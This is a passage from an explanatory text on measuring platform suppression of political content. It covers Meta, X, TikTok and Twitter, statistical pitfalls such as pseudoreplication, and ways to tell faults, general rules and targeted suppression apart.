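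Meta told the BBC that it had taken "temporary product and policy measures" in October 2023 and that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. It called any suggestion that it had deliberately suppressed a particular voice "unequivocally false". It also confirmed a leaked account that Instagram had begun moderating Palestinians' comments more strictly, which Meta said was necessary because of a spike in hateful content. That change applied to comments on a different platform, so it doesn't explain the drop on Facebook, but it shows that Meta was willing to treat Palestinian users differently. *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) describes later research by the digital rights group 7amleh and Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University. That research draws on 3,520 complaints, so it can't measure how much reach the pages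 lost.

A comparison group can also show that a problem is specific to one outlet. According to The Verge's *Is X suppressing New York Times links?*, the news site Semafor found in 2023 that shares of New York Times stories on X had fallen sharply since mid-July, while shares of competitors' stories had not. A penalty on all news links would have hurt the competitors too. X had slowed down links to the Times that August, but The Verge notes that nobody had confirmed X caused the fall.

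### Musk's own account

The same design can detect a boost. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) analysed posts on X from January 1 to October 25, 2024, and found a sudden rise in engagement with Musk's account around July 13, the day he endorsed Trump for president. They compared his account with those of other prominent political figures, including Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. The last column is calculated from their figures using the formula above.

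| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

Part of Musk's rise was therefore common to everyone. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports the rest as about 6.4 million extra views per post, but subtracting raw numbers exaggerates the effect for large accounts. Musk's posts had already averaged 4.43 million more views than the others'. If every account had grown by the same 57%, Musk would still have gained about 2.5 million more views per post than the rest.

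A larger problem is that someone tried to assassinate Trump on July 13, which prompted Musk's endorsement the same day. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the study never mentions the attempt. The shooting would have drawn people to X whatever its algorithm did, and the endorsement gave them a reason to look at Musk in particular. The people behind the comparison accounts were posting during the same news, but none of them owned the platform or had just made headlines by backing a candidate.

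The study also used only ten accounts to compare the parties. The five Democratic accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Graham and Andrejevic say that without access to the company's systems, it is impossible to know whether X boosted its owner's posts.

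An earlier episode shows roughly what a boost looks like from outside. In February 2023, Musk openly discussed changes to Twitter's algorithm, and users began to complain that his posts were filling their feeds. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared views of his tweets with views of Joe Biden's. From February 13 to 16, views of Musk's tweets rose to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month, while Biden's showed no such jump. Twitter had shown Musk's tweets to more people, but the share of viewers who liked or replied to them did not change.

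In 2024, by contrast, Graham and Andrejevic's figures imply that likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the comparison accounts. These increases suggest that people really were more interested in politics after the shooting. Musk's smaller rise could mean that his posts also received an algorithmic boost, or that they drew curious people who didn't like him.

Gravino and colleagues also suggest looking at other platforms. If Google searches for Musk and Reddit posts about him had risen as much as his views on X in July 2024, there would be less reason to suspect the algorithm. This check is imperfect because a boost on one platform can get people talking on others. Discussion of Musk elsewhere also peaked during the four days in February 2023.

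Finally, a jump can come from a change in what the numbers count. In late 2025, websites were counting visits from people who had never clicked a link on X, because X's app had begun loading linked pages in the background whenever someone opened a post. The Hacker News user stillatit worked this out in *X is opening any tweet link in a webview*, after seeing visits to an online shop double or triple overnight. The head of Substack, a newsletter company, celebrated the surge in traffic from X and thought X had stopped suppressing links.

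### The dispute over TikTok hashtags

In November 2023 TikTok defended itself against accusations of bias against Israel by comparing the number of posts under certain hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. A month later, the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) applied the same method to topics sensitive to the Chinese government, because TikTok was then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The institute, which studies online threats, expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for each TikTok post because Instagram has more users. Hashtags about pop culture and American politics, used as a placebo comparison, had ratios of around 2. The ratios for sensitive topics were much higher.

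| Hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post | Share of Instagram posts that would have to predate TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Israel | 6.2 | 68% |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 | 76% |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 | 82% |
| Taiwan | 15.3 | 87% |
| Tibet | 37.7 | 95% |

Hashtags supporting Kashmir, which the institute regards as serving China's interests, had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok as on Instagram. The institute saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests. In *TikTok Editorial Analysis* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier first wrote that the method looked sound, then added a note about readers' complaints.

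The best-known criticism came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The counts covered every post since each platform began, and Instagram opened in 2010, seven years before TikTok's international launch. A topic that people mostly discussed before 2017 would therefore look scarce on TikTok. Cato added that TikTok's users are younger, and that people who were at college during the Tibetan unrest of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet than people who were infants at the time.

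The last column of the table tests the first objection. It shows what percentage of Instagram's posts would have to predate TikTok's launch to produce the observed ratio, if Instagram has had two posts for every TikTok post since then. For Tibet the answer is 95%, which seems high even for a cause that has faded. For Ukraine it is 76%, which is not believable, because hashtags such as #standwithukraine became popular with the Russian invasion of 2022. The age of the platforms therefore can't be the whole explanation.

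Differences between the two apps' users may explain more. India, which has a large Tibetan exile community, banned TikTok in 2020 but still allows Instagram. The Taiwan hashtags included #amazingtaiwan and #taiwanlife, which suit holiday pictures, and Instagram began as an app for sharing photos. A better placebo comparison would have used regional causes that China has no stake in, such as Catalan independence. If the ratios for those causes also ranged from 5 to 40, the ratios in the table would be weak evidence of suppression.

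The Kashmir figure is also suspect. The institute counted over 225 million TikTok posts under #standwithkashmir, about ten times as many as under all the other political hashtags in its sample combined. It doubted that this could happen without TikTok's knowledge, but spam or a counting error would be at least as likely an explanation.

A more basic problem is that these are counts of posts, not views. If TikTok demoted every video about Tibet so that nobody saw them, the number of videos under the hashtag would stay the same, at least until people gave up posting. The ratio could reveal that TikTok had deleted videos or blocked a hashtag. According to NBC News' *TikTok’s content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*, the company admitted blocking "China Virus", which it called hate speech. But the ratio is poor evidence for or against demotion, and this applies equally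 to TikTok's original use of it.

Cato called for a study limited to a period when both platforms existed. Soon after the report came out, TikTok disabled the tool that displayed the hashtag counts, so nobody can repeat the original measurement. In a follow-up report, the Network Contagion Research Institute instead used test accounts, presented as belonging to 16-year-old Americans, to search for the sensitive topics on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

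## When an apparent gap in reach is a statistical error

An auditor who scrapes the same view counts every hour can soon collect hundreds of thousands of readings. Most of them only repeat earlier ones, yet their number makes a comparison look very precise. Ibrahim and Girmay analysed one set of TikTok data in two ways, changing the unit of analysis, meaning what they counted as one observation. One analysis produced overwhelming statistical evidence of a gap in reach between two political sides, and the other produced none.

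### One data set, two answers

The researchers chose 67 accounts before collecting any data, by searching Google for prominent voices on each side of three topics: Israel and Palestine, Donald Trump, and US immigration enforcement. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers and belonged to party organisations, armed forces, news outlets and individual creators. From 3 to 28 April 2026, software recorded the public counters on the accounts' recent posts every hour, producing 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos.

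The researchers classified each video's topic by a vote of three language models, and 940 videos concerned one of the topics. The researchers then assigned each video to the side its author publicly supported. This assignment matched the models' classification of the video 93% of the time, and equally often for Arabic and English.

They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers, which is the p-score multiplied by 1,000. To compare the sides, they used an effect size called Cliff's delta, which Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff’s Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, recommend for data that don't follow a bell curve. The calculation pairs every account on side A with every account on side B:

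δ = (pairs in which A is higher − pairs in which A is lower) / all pairs.

A delta of 0 means neither side tends to be higher, and a delta of 1 means every account on side A is higher than every account on side B. Relevant videos came from 13 pro-Israeli and 12 pro-Palestinian accounts, which makes 156 pairs. The pro-Israeli account had more views per follower in about 83 of them and the pro-Palestinian account in about 73, so delta was 10/156, or 0.06.

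| What counts as one observation | Effect size (δ), Israel/Palestine | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| An account | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| A video | 0.24 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| An hourly reading | No more than 0.24 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |

The Trump videos followed the same pattern. The p-value was 0.71 when comparing accounts, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ when comparing videos, and too small for the software to represent when comparing hourly readings. The immigration topic had only 11 accounts and 21 videos, too few to support any conclusion.

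### Why hourly readings add so little

Statisticians call the error in the last row pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In the paper's example, a researcher measures two rats ten times each to test whether they come from a population with an average score of 50, which is true. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the researcher wrongly rejects that average. Averaging each rat's scores first gives a p-value of 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would provide more information about those rats, but not about the population.

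A TikTok video's view count at three o'clock is likewise almost the same as its count at two o'clock. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this similarity as the share of all the variation that lies between videos, as opposed to between readings of one video. Ibrahim and Girmay found that r was 0.98. If each video has m readings, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r.

This is the quantity under the square root in the earlier calculation for volunteers who each supply several readings. Dividing the number of readings by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent readings that would be equally informative.

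The 940 relevant videos had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, so the design effect was 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. The effective sample size was therefore about 960, which means that 184 readings of a video gave little more information than one reading.

Even 960 is too high a count of independent observations for a comparison between sides, because the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. Videos from the same account share an audience, a style, a language and any penalty the platform applies to the account. The 406 videos behind the Israel/Palestine comparison came from 25 accounts, an average of 16 each. If the correlation between one account's videos were 0.3, the design effect from clustering by account would be about 5.6, and the 406 videos would carry about as much information as 73 independent ones.

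A correlation of that size can raise the false-positive rate substantially. Lazic cites a calculation in which a correlation of 0.3 within two groups of ten observations each raises the rate from 5% to 37%. Professional scientists often make this mistake too. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. It found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and correct replication in 22%. The rest did not give enough information to tell.

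Pseudoreplication explains the tiny p-values, but not why the effect size also grew. Ibrahim and Girmay describe the effect size as essentially unchanged across the three units, yet on Israel and Palestine it was four times as large for videos as for accounts (0.24 against 0.06), and on Trump it was five times as large (0.40 against 0.08). This is probably because the two analyses weight accounts differently. The number of relevant videos per account ranged from one to 164, with a median of five. The account with 164 videos counts 164 times in the video analysis, so a few prolific accounts can create a gap that the typical account does not experience.

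### Shuffling the labels

The researchers also checked the tests for false alarms. They kept the view counts unchanged, randomly reassigned the accounts to the two sides 3,000 times, and ran each test on every shuffled version. Since the sides were now random, any significant result had to be a false alarm.

The account-level test raised a false alarm 4% of the time, close to the 5% expected at the usual threshold. The test on pooled hourly readings raised one 95% of the time, so an auditor using it would almost always find suppression, whether or not there was any. By a rough calculation, a test with that false-alarm rate must underestimate chance variation about thirtyfold. Repeated readings of the same videos account for a factor of about 13 (the square root of 180), which alone would produce false alarms 88% of the time. The rest presumably comes from the similarity between videos by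 the same account.

Economists found a similar problem in before-and-after comparisons. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) assigned imaginary laws at random to American states and tested whether the laws had affected women's wages. Up to 45% of them appeared to have a significant effect under the standard method, because a state's wages in one year resemble its wages in the next. An auditor who compares an account's daily views before and after a suspected penalty could make the same mistake. Testing a few dozen invented penalty dates would reveal the error.

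Shuffling can also produce the p-value, in what statisticians call a permutation test. The ten-account example near the beginning had only 252 possible arrangements, but 25 accounts can be split into groups of 13 and 12 in about 5.2 million ways. The researchers therefore drew 20,000 arrangements at random and counted how many produced a gap at least as large as the real one. For reach, 91% did on Israel and Palestine, and 75% did on Trump. This method needs no assumption about how view counts are distributed, but it can't distinguish suppression from any other difference between the two groups of accounts.

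### Treating every post as independent

Ibrahim and Girmay insist that pooling is a real practice, and their main academic example is a study of the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. In *The Image War Moves to TikTok*, Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai (2025) compared 318 English-language posts, 126 under #gazaunderattack and 192 under #israelunderattack. They found that the pro-Palestinian posts received more likes, comments and shares, even after controlling for follower count and the kind of message. The analysis treated each post as an independent observation and did not account for several posts having the same author.

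Correlation between posts by the same person matters more when the sample has fewer authors. If nearly every post came from a different person, it would make almost no difference. If 60 people wrote about five posts each, and posts by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 318 posts would provide about as much information as 140 independent ones, which would weaken the evidence but not eliminate it.

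The example also doesn't fit the argument well. Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai studied how each side appealed to foreign audiences and how people responded, not whether TikTok was suppressing anyone. They used one set of figures per post, with no hourly readings, so the fairest comparison is with the video row of the table, where the p-value is 4 × 10⁻⁴. That p-value is still misleadingly small, but the p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ comes from more extreme pooling than theirs.

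### Differences between the two sides

Counting accounts instead of readings avoids false precision, but the accounts on the two sides may still differ in ways unrelated to their opinions. Ibrahim and Girmay measured three confounders.

Account size affects views per follower because views do not rise in proportion to followers. For the Trump accounts, views grew roughly as followers to the power 0.73, so an account with twice the followers got about 1.7 times the views. For the Israel/Palestine accounts, the power was close to zero, so follower count barely predicted views. The median pro-Palestinian account had 274,000 followers and the median pro-Israeli account had 75,000. If views don't depend on followers, the larger account will have 72% fewer views per follower even without suppression. On the Trump topic, the two sides' accounts were closer in size, and the same calculation gives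 a gap of about 10%.

Video age skewed the comparison in the same direction. The median pro-Israeli video was already 128 hours old when the software first recorded it, whereas the median pro-Palestinian video was less than an hour old. Many pro-Palestinian readings were therefore taken when the video had hardly begun to collect views, and pooling compares them with readings from older videos that had already found most of their audience. To limit this problem, the researchers used only the highest count recorded for each video in their account-level analysis. They also repeated the analysis with videos first recorded within 24 hours of posting and again found no significant gap in reach.

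Language is harder to deal with, because the pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israeli accounts almost never did. A difference in reach could reflect the size of the Arabic-speaking audience, the way TikTok handles Arabic, or the opinions expressed. No statistical adjustment can separate these when one side has almost no Arabic videos, so the researchers could only leave the Arabic videos out. Among English videos, delta was −0.21, meaning the pro-Palestinian accounts had slightly more reach, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). This result provides little evidence about whether TikTok suppresses pro-Palestinian videos in Arabic.

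### When a few videos get most of the views

View counts are extremely uneven, which makes averages unreliable. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), Steel, Ruths and colleagues collected nearly every post still available from one hour in April 2024, more than five million. The posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common count was about 100. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the top 0.1% of videos got 58.8% of all views and the bottom 80% got 1.6%, according to *Shorter Is Different* (2024).

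A few very popular videos can give one side a higher mean view count even when its median is lower. *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, by Radway and Edelson, found this in a week of TikTok videos from September 2025. Pro-Palestinian videos had a mean of about 11,500 views and a median of 472, while pro-Israeli videos had a mean of about 2,400 and a median of 565. An advocate for either side could cite just the mean or just the median to claim that TikTok favoured the other side.

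Ibrahim and Girmay took the median of each account's videos and compared accounts by rank, so that a viral video counted only as one high value. This is a sensible precaution against luck, but it makes one kind of suppression harder to find. A platform could let every video reach its usual few hundred viewers but stop the promising ones from spreading further. The account would lose most of its potential audience, and its median would hardly change.

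### Testing many things and choosing among analyses

For each of three topics, the study tested differences in reach, engagement per view, and how quickly videos gained views. Running nine tests raises the risk of at least one false positive, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results an auditor reports as significant. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests, and divides it by its rank. If a corrected value is larger than any that come after it, the procedure lowers it to the smallest of those later values.

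The correction did not change the findings on reach, because none of them was significant before it. For engagement, measured as likes, comments, shares and saves divided by views, the result depends on how many tests are corrected for. Anti-Trump accounts had higher engagement than pro-Trump ones (p = 0.016), and pro-Palestinian accounts had higher engagement than pro-Israeli ones (p = 0.007). Correcting for the three engagement tests raises these p-values to 0.025 and 0.021, still below 0.05. Correcting for all nine tests raises them to 0.073 and 0.064, so neither difference is significant.

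An auditor could choose whichever correction gave the answer they preferred. Ibrahim and Girmay had committed to the first correction in a pre-registration, a plan they fixed before running any tests. The plan also specified the account as the unit of analysis.

They also checked how much their other choices mattered by running 24 reasonable versions of the analysis. The versions varied in the unit of analysis, the outcome and whether they included videos in other languages. Nineteen of the 24 results were statistically significant, but those 19 did not all point in the same direction. Researchers call a chart of all such results a specification curve. Someone who ran only one version, or published only the most striking one, could have reported suppression of either side.

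The count of 19 is less alarming than it sounds, because some versions tested engagement, which probably did differ. When the researchers analyzed the data by account, half of the versions were significant, including all of those that tested engagement and none of those that tested reach. When they analyzed it by hourly reading, every version was significant.

### What the null result leaves open

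Ibrahim and Girmay's conclusion that there was no evidence of "moderate-to-large reach suppression" is fair, but their claim that their data rule it out is too strong.

The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.41 to 0.51 for Israel and Palestine and from −0.34 to 0.49 for Trump. Positive figures mean the pro-Israeli or pro-Trump side had more reach. By Meissel and Yao's rules of thumb, a delta of 0.33 is a medium effect and 0.47 is a large one. The study therefore rules out only effects at the upper end of the scale.

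The loss of views that corresponds to a delta of 0.5 depends on how much accounts vary. Suppose the natural logarithm of typical reach has a standard deviation of 1.5 among accounts on the same side, so that about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of 4.5 of the median. A penalty that halved the views of every account on one side would then produce a delta of about 0.26, well inside both intervals. A delta of 0.5 would require a penalty that removed about three-quarters of the views.

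The researchers' own adjusted model gives results in the same direction. It compares the peak views of individual videos, adjusts for followers and video age, and treats videos by the same account as related. The table converts the model's results from logarithms into ratios.

| Comparison | Estimated ratio of views | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Israeli to pro-Palestinian videos | 1.6 | 0.45 to 5.4 |
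| Pro-Trump to anti-Trump videos | 2.3 | 0.9 to 6.0 |

Neither ratio differs significantly from 1. The p-value for the Trump videos was 0.07, and it rose to 0.22 when the researchers switched to a method better suited to a few dozen accounts. But the intervals are so wide that pro-Palestinian videos could have been getting less than a fifth of the views of comparable pro-Israeli ones. Ibrahim and Girmay say the Trump result points towards the establishment side (the pro-Trump accounts) "rather than against the oppositional one". The ratio only compares the two sides, though, so suppression of anti-Trump videos could produce the same result.

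The study's power calculation shows its limits more clearly. If the true effect had been 0.5, the study would have had a 63–70% chance of detecting it, depending on the topic. At 0.6, the chance would have been 76–89%. Under the assumption above, the chance of detecting a penalty that halved views would have been only about 20%.

The design would also miss some kinds of suppression almost regardless of their strength. The researchers say they did not try to identify demotion of single posts within an account. If a platform completely hides one in five of an account's posts, the account's median view count falls to what was previously roughly the 37th percentile. If the natural logarithm of views has a standard deviation of 1 across posts, that is a drop of about 27%, which would be hard to distinguish from the differences between accounts.

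Public view counts are also worldwide totals. If TikTok showed a video to fewer people in the United States only, the total would barely fall for a creator whose audience was mostly in the Middle East. Because the researchers looked for prominent accounts, they were unlikely to find anyone whom TikTok had kept from becoming prominent.

### Why engaged viewers don't disprove suppression

Only the difference in engagement held up at the account level. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got the stronger response, with deltas of −0.51 for Trump and −0.64 for Israel and Palestine. Their viewers were much more likely to like, share and save videos, but hardly more likely to comment. Ibrahim and Girmay suggest that a more engaged audience better explains what people take for a shadowban, but they accept that high engagement per view does not by itself rule out suppression.

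Suppressing a video can raise its engagement rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. A platform shows a video to 2,000 of its author's followers, 15% of whom like it, and to 8,000 strangers, 5% of whom like it. That makes 700 likes from 10,000 views, a rate of 7%. If the platform suppresses the video by showing it to the same followers but only 2,000 strangers, it gets 400 likes from 4,000 views, a rate of 10%. Views fall by 60%, but the engagement rate rises because followers, who are more likely to like the video, go from 20% of its viewers to 50%.

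High engagement with ordinary reach could even be a reason for suspicion. Early responses earn a post more views, so one might expect the side with more enthusiastic viewers to have greater reach. If its reach is only equal, a penalty could be cancelling out its advantage. This argument is not conclusive either, since Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time, which is not public, matters more to TikTok's recommendations than likes do.

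The engagement result shows that 25 or 31 accounts are enough to detect a large difference, but not whether they are enough to detect a moderate one.

### Five steps, and what they cost

Ibrahim and Girmay end with a protocol for anyone who wants to claim that a platform treats two sides differently:

1. Analyse the data at the level of the independent unit, and report the design effect and the effective sample size before running any pooled test.
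2. State what the independent unit is. If the sides consist of accounts, it is the account. If the suspected penalty applies to single posts, use a statistical model that allows for posts by the same author being related.
3. Deal with account size, video age, language and region before attributing a gap to political views.
4. Register the planned analyses in advance, and publish the results of all reasonable versions.
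5. Report the statistical power and state how large an effect the study can exclude. Keep claims about causes for randomised experiments on the platform itself.

Avoiding this error makes an audit slower and more expensive, mainly because the auditor has to find enough accounts. With the same assumed variation as before, an auditor would need about 74 accounts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty that halves views. The Israel/Palestine comparison had 13 and 12. Taking more readings from the same accounts is a poor substitute for adding accounts. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives a medical example in which a trial with four doctors needs almost 320 patients to reach 80% power, whereas one with 16 doctors needs only 160. The correlation between patients of the same doctor in that example is just 0.017. Extra readings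 of a video would help even less than extra patients, because the correlation between hourly readings is close to 1.

Auditors have to plan for this at the start, because a correct analysis can't make up for having too few accounts. Lazic and colleagues warn that a corrected analysis can have so little statistical power that the experiment is of little use. Hourly readings are still useful for finding out when a video stopped spreading, but a daily reading would have been almost as good for comparing the two sides.

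The third step may be impossible for some disputes. To hold language constant, an auditor needs pro-Israeli accounts that post in Arabic, and TikTok may have too few of them to compare. Pre-registration is difficult when a suspected penalty lasts only a few days, unless the auditor has a plan and a list of accounts ready before the news breaks. Only the company can run randomised experiments on the platform or let someone else run them.

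Newsrooms and campaign groups can do some of this by pooling accounts and agreeing on the analysis beforehand, but a creator with only one account cannot, because measuring it every hour still gives a sample of one.

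## Telling a fault, a general rule and targeted suppression apart

After establishing that some accounts or posts reach fewer people, an auditor needs to find out why. A broken server, a spam filter and an order to silence somebody can all produce the same gap in reach. They differ in whom they affect, when they begin and what makes them stop.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who loses reach | When it starts | What ends it |
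|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Everyone who depends on the broken part, such as a data centre or an app version, whatever they post about | At an outage or a software update | A repair, after which everyone recovers at about the same time |
| General rule | Anyone who does what the rule covers, on any side of a dispute | When the company changes the rule, or when an account starts the behaviour | The account changes its behaviour, or the company changes the rule |
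| Targeted suppression | People with a certain identity or opinion, including those who behave just like unaffected accounts | Often after a political event, a government complaint or a change of owner | The company lifts it, or the person conceals the identity or opinion |
| Loss of interest | Accounts whose subject or style has become less popular | Gradually, or when the news moves on | Interest returns, usually on other platforms too |

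Real cases can fit more than one row. The 2018 dispute over Twitter's search box involved a general rule that went wrong. Monje (2019), in *Testimony of Carlos Monje*, told a Senate subcommittee on Twitter's behalf that the company used signals from accounts' behaviour to find those likely to be abusive. A change in how search used these signals removed 600,000 accounts worldwide from the search suggestions, including 53 belonging to American politicians. Twitter said it had not intended this and fixed the problem within 24 hours of identifying it. A company can also target people by choosing a general rule that it knows will mostly affect them.

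### Clusters of hidden accounts on Twitter

Twitter attributed some of its visibility problems in 2018 to bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues tested that explanation in April 2020. They reasoned that a bug would hit accounts at random, so hidden accounts should be spread evenly across the platform.

The researchers started with four kinds of account: random users, bots listed by the website Bot Sentinel, celebrities, and deputies in the French parliament. They looked through 33 recent tweets from each account to find the accounts it had replied to or retweeted, then did the same for those accounts. This gave each starting account a neighbourhood of up to about 1,100 accounts. Using 86 computers, they tested every account that had tweeted since the start of 2019 for suggestion, search and ghost bans, and counted it as hidden if it had any of the three.

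| Starting accounts | Neighbourhoods | Profiles | Hidden profiles | Share hidden | Hidden share of a hidden account's neighbours | Hidden share of other accounts' neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French deputies | 492 | 348,640 | 1,746 | 0.50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Celebrities | 1,211 | 908,131 | 6,805 | 0.74% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Bots | 1,436 | 1,179,949 | 23,358 | 1.97% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Random users | 947 | 424,489 | 9,967 | 2.34% | 16.9% | 2.1% |

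These rates describe whole neighbourhoods, so 0.50% is not the rate for the deputies alone. The random users were not a representative sample of Twitter either. The researchers could sample only accounts created before late 2015, and they discarded 93% of them because those accounts had not interacted with anyone since 2019.

Accounts around random users were nearly five times as likely to be hidden as accounts around deputies. A bug that affected everyone equally would not produce that difference. In all four groups, hidden accounts also had more hidden neighbours than other accounts did.

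For a formal test, the researchers used only the random users' neighbourhoods. Their null hypothesis was that Twitter hid each account independently with the same probability, μ = 0.0234. The probability of finding exactly k hidden accounts in a neighbourhood of n is then

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] μᵏ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The null hypothesis predicts about 16 hidden accounts in a neighbourhood of 703, with a standard deviation of 4. In one neighbourhood of that size, about 319 accounts (45.4%) were hidden. The probability of this under the null hypothesis is 1.26 × 10⁻³¹⁵, according to the paper. In the next four most extreme neighbourhoods, between 22.7% and 44.3% of accounts were hidden. Some other large neighbourhoods had far fewer hidden accounts than the hypothesis predicts.

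Le Merrer and colleagues then tried a simple model of an epidemic. In this model, Twitter first hides each account with probability p₀. Each account hidden in this first round then passes the ban to each of its neighbours with probability β. For an account with k neighbours, the overall chance of being hidden is roughly

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₀β)ᵏ].

Many pairs of values for p₀ and β would reproduce the overall rate of 2.34%. To choose between them, the researchers examined every link between a hidden account and a neighbour. The neighbour was also hidden in 9.3% of cases, nearly four times the overall rate. The best-fitting values were p₀ = 0.015 and β = 0.0955. With these values and the average of 5.45 neighbours, the formula gives 2.3%, close to the observed rate.

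The epidemic model fitted the data better than the uniform bug model. The researchers simulated the epidemic model 10,000 times on each neighbourhood and calculated how probable the real number of hidden accounts was. The real number was likely under the epidemic model 2.68 times as often as under the uniform bug model, and unlikely under the uniform bug model 5.35 times as often as under the epidemic model.

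However, the epidemic model doesn't explain the most striking neighbourhoods. Among 703 accounts, it would start with about 11 hidden ones. If each had five or six neighbours, they would pass the ban to about six more. The expected total is about 16, the same as for a uniform bug, so a total of 319 would be extremely unlikely unless the accounts were far more densely connected than average. The comparison couldn't show how poorly the model fits here, because 10,000 simulations can't measure probabilities much smaller than 1 in 10,000.

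### Why clusters don't prove intent

The binomial test rules out a bug that hits every account independently and with equal probability, but few real faults work like that. A fault is more likely to affect everyone who uses the same server, language or app version. These people often talk to one another, so the affected accounts can form clusters. Spam filters also produce clusters, because spammers tend to repost each other.

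Imagine a platform with 10,000 accounts in 100 communities of 100. In four of the communities half the accounts are hidden, and everywhere else none are, which makes 200 hidden accounts, or 2%. If the platform hid each account independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of finding at least 50 hidden accounts in a given community would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁷. An auditor could safely reject the uniform bug, but any of these causes would fit:

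- The four communities write in Thai, and half of the platform's search index for Thai has failed.
- They are fans of a band who post identical messages to win an online vote, and a spam filter has hidden the busiest half.
- They support an opposition party, and the platform has hidden the busiest half at a government's request.

The counts and the p-value are the same in each case. To tell the causes apart, the auditor would need accounts that share one of these features but not the others, such as those of Thai speakers who are not interested in the party.

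An epidemic model can fit the pattern of bans well even if bans don't spread from person to person. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that data on who is connected to whom cannot in general separate contagion from the tendency of similar people to form ties without strong assumptions. If people who post 200 times a day mostly talk to each other, a filter against heavy posting will hide groups of connected users without any ban spreading. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share an environment, which can affect all of them at once. On a social platform, a regional outage would have this effect.

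But Twitter did have a general rule that could make bans spread. Monje listed some of the signals it used to find abusive accounts, such as having no confirmed email address and repeatedly mentioning people who didn't follow the account. He also said Twitter was examining how accounts were connected to others that broke its rules. According to the Associated Press, Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, said the 2018 filtering had depended on the activity of the affected accounts' followers. A rule like this would hide people connected to rule-breakers regardless of their politics. Nobody outside Twitter knows whether it still used the same signals in April 2020.

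Two other results from Le Merrer's team also suggest a filter. The team found 41,071 suggestion bans, 23,219 search bans and 3,681 ghost bans. Every account with a ghost ban also had a search ban, and 97% had a suggestion ban, but only 9% of accounts with a suggestion ban had a ghost ban. Three unrelated faults would be very unlikely to overlap this way. The researchers compare the pattern to penalties that grow harsher for worse or repeated offences. A single abuse score with three thresholds would also produce it.

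The team then trained software to recognise hidden accounts from 18 items of profile data. On a test set in which half the accounts were hidden, it was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It relied most on the numbers of pictures posted, accounts followed, tweets written and tweets liked. This suggests that Twitter's decisions were related to how people used the platform. The result doesn't rule out political targeting, because the data did not include anyone's opinions.

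Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that bans were local and did not resemble a uniform bug, and their evidence supports this well. They note that a single snapshot could not show whether bans appeared all at once or passed gradually between neighbours, or whether accounts recovered after interacting less with hidden users. Knowing either would have helped to distinguish a fault from a rule.

### The TikTok outage of January 2026

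Timing was central to the complaints about TikTok in January 2026. On 22 January the company announced that a group of mainly American investors, including the technology company Oracle, had taken control of its US business. Oracle is led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. On 24 January a federal agent killed Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. TikTok began to malfunction the next morning.

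Users made three main allegations: that videos critical of Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could not be posted or got no views, that TikTok was suppressing videos about Pretti's death, and that their feeds had become much less political. TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data centre. *TikTok Users Say They're Being Censored After New Owners Were Announced* (Brown, 2026) quotes a further company statement that videos might show zero views because of "a display error caused by server timeouts".

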